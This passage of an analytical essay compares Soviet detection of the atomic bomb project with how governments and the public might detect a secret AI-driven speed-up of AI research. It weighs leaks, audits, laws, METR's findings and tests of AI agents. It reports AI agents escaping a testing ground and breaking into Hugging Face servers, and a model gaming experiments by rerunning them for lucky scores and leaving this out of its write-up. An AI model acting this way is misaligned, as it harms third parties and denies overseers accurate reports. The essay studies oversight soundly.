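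Each person might also become more likely to talk. Someone who believes their employer is secretly gaining enormous power has a stronger reason to speak out than someone who dislikes a product. A company that replaced most of its researchers would also have many former employees who knew what it was working on when they left, though it could pass off the layoffs as ordinary cost-cutting.

AI agents can also expose a company's secrets. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). If an internal model misbehaves like this on someone else's computers, the company may have to explain what the model is.

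A capable foreign agency would probably find out about a long acceleration in AI progress. Only a few companies could attempt one, so the agency would know where to look. It would need only one recruit or hacker to succeed, and as AI Frontiers points out, the agency could spend years recruiting people at every level of a company while its hackers worked from outside.

### When an employee speaks out

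An employee who wanted to warn the public would have a harder task than a spy, because the public would have to believe the warning. Suppose a researcher posts online that AI is massively speeding up the company's work. Readers have seen many such claims, often from people with AI products to sell, and cannot check this one. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* carried a subheading about "growing internal panic over runaway recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that keeps improving itself. Readers could not tell from the subheading alone whether the report was true or exaggerated.

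As an illustration, if such a post is 50 per cent likely in a year with an acceleration and 40 per cent likely in a year without one, the likelihood ratio is 1.25. The post would then raise a 10 per cent chance of an acceleration to only 12 per cent. If the employee instead publishes documents that experts can check, and this is 10 per cent likely with an acceleration and 0.5 per cent likely without one, the ratio is 20. The same 10 per cent chance would then rise to 69 per cent. A company could make honest posts even less informative by letting false rumours spread.

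Internal messages, records of experiments or papers on a new method might convince specialists. The 3,000 pages that Kurchatov read in 1944 were more credible because there were so many of them, but quantity would prove little today, since an AI system could easily write as many consistent pages. Two leakers who did not know about each other, like Fuchs and Hall, would be harder to fake, as would a method that outside researchers could try for themselves.

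Employees also have to consider that they could lose their jobs. By 2 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, ABC News reports, the company said it had fired them for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

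The researchers dispute this. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak said he was told it was because of how he had communicated with METR, an independent non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Talking to METR, he said, was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that the company's statements about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

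OpenAI gave no further details, so it is hard to judge between the two accounts, and neither side said the dispute concerned a hidden acceleration. Even if OpenAI was right about its policies, other employees may now be more cautious with outsiders the company has invited in. Harris and Harris recount an earlier case, in which OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he had criticised the company's security in an internal memo.

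### What officials can see

Governments can also ask companies for access. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. Because that period is counted back from a release date, the framework does not seem to cover a model that a company keeps for itself.

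On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the name refers to AI in general. Duball describes the accord as self-regulation, with independent audits and stronger internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

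In early December, the companies agreed on deadlines. By the end of the year, each must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the deadline. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

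An auditor working inside a company could learn of a model long before its release, or of one that the company never releases. But it is unclear whether auditors will see models that companies use only for their own research. An auditor could also find a model safe without considering how much it had sped up the company's research. Because the company hires the auditor, its managers will probably learn the findings first.

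California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law defines such risks as those of mass casualties or at least a billion dollars of damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping control. A company could therefore comply without mentioning how fast its research was going. The state's public-records law does not give citizens access to the summaries.

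The same Act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. An engineer with a different job, or a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper, would have to rely on other laws.

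The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly places duties on developers that put their models on the European market. Its preamble excludes models that developers use only internally, if the work is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. Lawyers could disagree about whether this exclusion covers a model that helps design the developer's next product. EU law also protects people who report breaches of the Act and, in some circumstances, those who go public, but a company could secretly accelerate its AI progress without breaching the Act.

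| Arrangement | Does it cover models used only internally? | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | Apparently not | US officials |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Unclear | The company, and perhaps the government |
| California's internal-use summaries | Yes, for catastrophic risk | State emergency officials |
| California's whistleblower protection | Yes, for certain safety staff | State or federal officials, or the company |
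| EU AI Act | Mostly not | The European Commission's AI Office |

### What a rival state would know

The public could be the last to learn of an acceleration in AI progress. Moscow knew of the British bomb project in autumn 1941, but most Americans first heard of the atomic bomb in August 1945. American officials partly intended this. General Groves worried that Congress would hear about the Manhattan Project's huge budget and cut off its funding. Wellerstein argues that the project's security succeeded against the Axis powers and against politicians and the public at home, but failed against the Soviet Union.

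A foreign government that discovered a secret AI acceleration would have good reasons to keep quiet. An announcement could expose its source, and it might prefer to use what it had learned to speed up its own work. A hostile intelligence service could then know more about an AI company than legislators and voters in the company's own country did. Their government might not know much more than they did. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that the government "doesn’t really know what’s going on in the labs", though this was before the order and the accord of 2026.

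A rival state might still go public if it wanted international pressure to slow the company down. But people would have even more reason to doubt it than to doubt an employee with no documents.

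## Where a bomb project and an AI acceleration differ

In 1942 the United States was hiding the existence of its bomb project, whereas AI companies say openly that they want AI to do their research. In June 2026 Anthropic published "When AI Builds Itself", and in July OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped to train a smaller one, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card did not mention this help. Outsiders know that such work is happening, but not how fast it is progressing.

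### Measuring the pace

To test how far AI agents could get with a research project, Kirgis and colleagues gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, one question to each. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

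Other ways of testing AI researchers have worse problems. Automatic scoring works only where success can be measured as a number. Conference reviewers can judge open-ended work, but not consistently. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that repeating the review process would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those that get in. Grading by the original authors avoids these problems, but it takes experts days, so it covered only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written them.

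The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could match a training technique, invented by people, in which an AI learns from its own mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the technique, each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent one as good. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's gave 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous count, and 15 per cent after adjustments, mainly for slower training. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Sol left this out of its write-up. Anyone who judged the pace of research by counting AI-written results would overestimate it.

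METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face incident, found that AI was adding more to AI research than these two tests might suggest. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

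The findings are compatible, because an assistant can double a team's speed without being able to run a project alone. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Tests of whole projects may show when AI no longer needs human help, but research could speed up greatly before then.

Even insiders struggled to measure the pace of AI progress. METR's main estimate, based on Anthropic's version of a public index of AI capabilities, was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. In August Anthropic had told the public that progress had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document said the speed-up had plausibly exceeded that factor,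 and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

Outsiders had less evidence. Epoch AI found that the best released models had improved at a steady 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. He argues that the scores of internal models make that reading untenable.

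The public also cannot check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

### Time to respond

Moscow took about a year after its first detailed report to issue its first order, and nearly four years to start a crash programme. It could move this slowly partly because the Americans were slow too, since they had to build enormous factories before they could make a bomb. An AI company that already has its computers may face no such delay.

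How long an AI acceleration would last depends on how much each advance in AI speeds up the next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a naive extrapolation of METR's finding leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra first estimates how much faster people must be working if the overall rate of progress has doubled. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training, and the growth rates of the two add up. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and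 experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, so by now the required increase may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve, close to Cotra's ten. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and Cotra's figure could easily be five or twenty.

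*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which many years of progress take only months. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* notes that there are reasons for progress to slow down as well as speed up.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the feedback. Take as one step the progress that used to need a year. At double speed, a step takes six months. If each later step takes a fixed fraction *q* of the time of the one before, all the steps together take at most

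6 / (1 − *q*) months

If *q* is one half, the steps take 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and the total approaches one year. If *q* is five sixths, they take 6, 5 and about 4.2 months, and the total approaches three years. If *q* is 1, the pace stays at double speed indefinitely. Real progress would run into limits before the steps became infinitely short, but only the early steps matter to an observer. The one-year and three-year accelerations first differ in the second step, which takes three months in the faster case and five in the slower, and a delayed product launch could hide that difference.

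The next table compares the Soviet timetable with accelerations of three lengths, assuming that a government gets its first good report on the day the acceleration begins.

| Length of acceleration | Time left at a first order, month 12 | Situation at a full programme, month 46 | How much faster than Moscow a full programme must start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None, over for 6 months | Over for 40 months | 7.7 times |
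| 1 year | None, just ending | Over for 34 months | 3.8 times |
| 3 years | 24 months | Over for 10 months | 1.3 times |

A government that took as long as Stalin did to give its first order would have time to act only in the three-year case, and even then it would start a full programme too late.

Outsiders are unlikely to notice an acceleration on the day it starts. METR dates the faster progress at Anthropic from October 2025 and published its assessment on 5 November 2026, about thirteen months later. The AI-driven part of the speed-up probably began after October, so the true delay may be shorter. But Anthropic invited METR in, which a company with something to hide would not have done.

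The table is too pessimistic in that some governments could respond to secret AI progress more easily than Moscow could respond to the Manhattan Project. Moscow was fighting for survival, Beria held back the evidence, and the country needed to build its own bomb. A government worried about a company on its own territory could order an inspection or a pause, which requires no factories. A foreign rival that wanted to catch up would be closer to Stalin's position, because it would need many chips and data centres.

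### Fogged film and radioactive dust

A nuclear explosion leaves evidence that nobody can retrieve. In the autumn of 1945, customers of Kodak, the American film manufacturer, complained of fogged X-ray film. Julian Webb, a physicist at the company, traced the damage to strawboard in the packaging, which a mill at Vincennes, Indiana, had made on 6 August, the day of the Hiroshima bombing. Kodak was already careful about its suppliers, because radium from wartime instrument dials had contaminated recycled cardboard. But the radiation from the strawboard halved about every month, which matched cerium-141, a product of fission, rather than radium.

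The cerium came from the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July, more than a thousand miles away. Wind had carried the fallout east, and rain had washed it into the river that supplied the mill. Webb published his findings in the *Physical Review* in 1949.

Kodak found the fallout by accident, and by then everyone knew about the bomb. In principle, though, someone with the right instruments could have found it in the three weeks before Hiroshima. The evidence would not have lasted long, because the cerium had a half-life of 32.5 days. About 64 per cent of it remained when the mill made the board, and about 2 per cent would remain after six months.

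By 1949 the Americans were looking for such debris on purpose. The Air Force had fitted weather aircraft with filters to collect it. On 3 September, five days after the Soviet test, one of these aircraft picked up radioactive dust while flying from Japan to Alaska. Later flights confirmed the finding.

Fission products also allow chemists to date an explosion, because they decay at different rates. If two of them start in the ratio *R*₀ and a sample now has the ratio *R*, its age is

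*t* = ln(*R*₀/*R*) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two decay rates. Barium-140 has a half-life of 12.75 days. If the ratio of barium-140 to cerium-141 has halved since the explosion, the debris is about 21 days old.

After President Truman's announcement, the Soviet news agency TASS suggested that the West had detected blasting for excavation, but blasting does not produce fission products. American intelligence had thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953, and the fission products on the filters showed that this estimate was about four years too late.

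They did so only after the Soviet Union had finished its bomb. Physical evidence of an unfinished project is harder to find, though not impossible. In 1944 American aircraft sampled the air over Germany for xenon-133, a gas that reactors release, and found none.

Training an AI model produces a file and releases nothing like the radioactive dust that drifts across borders after a bomb test. A famous proof is an unmistakable sign of progress, but only if the company publishes it. The nearest thing to fallout is probably the traces an AI agent leaves when it breaks into somebody else's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Investigators can learn from those traces that a capable model has misbehaved, but they learn little about how fast its successors are coming.

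People also disagree about when an AI acceleration has happened, whereas it is clear whether a bomb has gone off. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", roughly double the fastest pace the company had sustained before AI contributed much. In early November 2026 the company said it might soon meet this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

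Satellite pictures show data centre buildings as large as football fields, and their power use is hard to conceal. But a building that runs chatbots for customers looks much like one that runs thousands of AIs doing research. An analyst could estimate how much of a company's computing power is left over after serving customers, but would need to know how much computing each model uses, which companies seldom publish. Even a large remainder could be ordinary training.

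### Customers, investors and testers

AI companies have many more observers than the Manhattan Project had. The Manhattan Project sold nothing and had no shareholders, whereas AI companies sell their models to people who notice when they improve, and independent testers can measure each release within days. *How good is Mythos?* tries to judge from publicly available data alone whether Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, was an unusually large jump. Nobody could have judged a bomb design from public data in this way.

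An AI acceleration can also leave traces in revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But combined growth can speed up without any company growing faster, if the fastest-growing company comes to make up more of the total. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If those rates stayed fixed at 3.5 and 10, the two companies' combined revenue would grow about 4.2-fold when Anthropic had a tenth of it, and about 8-fold when Anthropic had seven tenths. Revenue also depends on what customers can buy, so a model that a company keeps for its own research adds nothing to it directly.

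Investors may be better placed than customers, because companies that sell shares have to warn investors of risks. Anthropic's remark that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, quoted by Cotra, came from a filing for a stock-market listing. Neither a private company with a few rich backers nor a state laboratory would have to publish such a filing.

Independent testers can see the most, but they depend on the companies for access. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, judged in January 2026 that outside evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. METR's visit to Anthropic was a large improvement, but it was also voluntary. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could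 affect its future access to companies.

### Could a jump happen in secret?

Sceptics think all these observers make a sudden secret jump unlikely. A bomb either explodes or it doesn't, because uranium below the critical mass does nothing useful. AI has improved gradually, and competition has pushed companies to sell each improvement. If gains remain gradual, outsiders will see them coming.

The tests of automated research support the sceptics, since agents that abandon hard problems after ten hours do not seem about to outpace everyone else. Naam (2026) asked the sceptics' question in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, six weeks before METR's finding. That finding, a doubling of pace at one company, does not refute the sceptics, because a doubling is far from an explosion. But it does suggest that outside experts can be too cautious. Mowshowitz reports that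 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

The best answer to the sceptics is that even a gradual acceleration inside a company can look like a jump from outside if the company keeps its usual release schedule or holds its best models back. Suppose released models improve by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and a company doubles its pace internally but releases only models that fit the old trend. After a year, its internal model would be 14 points ahead of its public one, a larger gap than the one of about 10 points between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 and its o3 of April 2025. When the company released that internal model, outsiders would see a year's progress at once.

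Competition limits how much progress a company can hide. A company three months ahead of its rivals can hide only about three months of the public field's progress before its released models fall behind theirs. This limit weakens as the acceleration continues, because a company improving twice as fast as its rivals gains a further year's lead on them every year. It also disappears if the leading companies all speed up and keep their best models for research. The sceptics' case is therefore stronger for the next few months than for the later part of a long acceleration.

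### What still carries over

Most of the differences that make an AI acceleration easier for outsiders to detect apply to companies. A secret government AI project would have no customers, prospectus or visiting testers, and its existence might well be secret, as the Manhattan Project's was in 1942. Missing researchers and papers would again be worth looking for, although AI may reduce the number of researchers who have to disappear.

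When a company is the one accelerating, the Soviet case is most useful for what it shows about the period after detection. In 1942 Khlopin had to guess from journals at what the NKVD already had on file. Similarly, Anthropic now holds the redacted evidence about its own pace, and METR's staff have seen it, but most officials and outside experts have to work from the published version. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the company for the rest. The Soviet intelligence sat in the files for a year before Kurchatov saw it, and he then needed only a few weeks to reach a firm view. If an AI acceleration lasted a year, the same delay would take up all of it, so a government would have to decide beforehand who sees such evidence and what measured pace would make it act.
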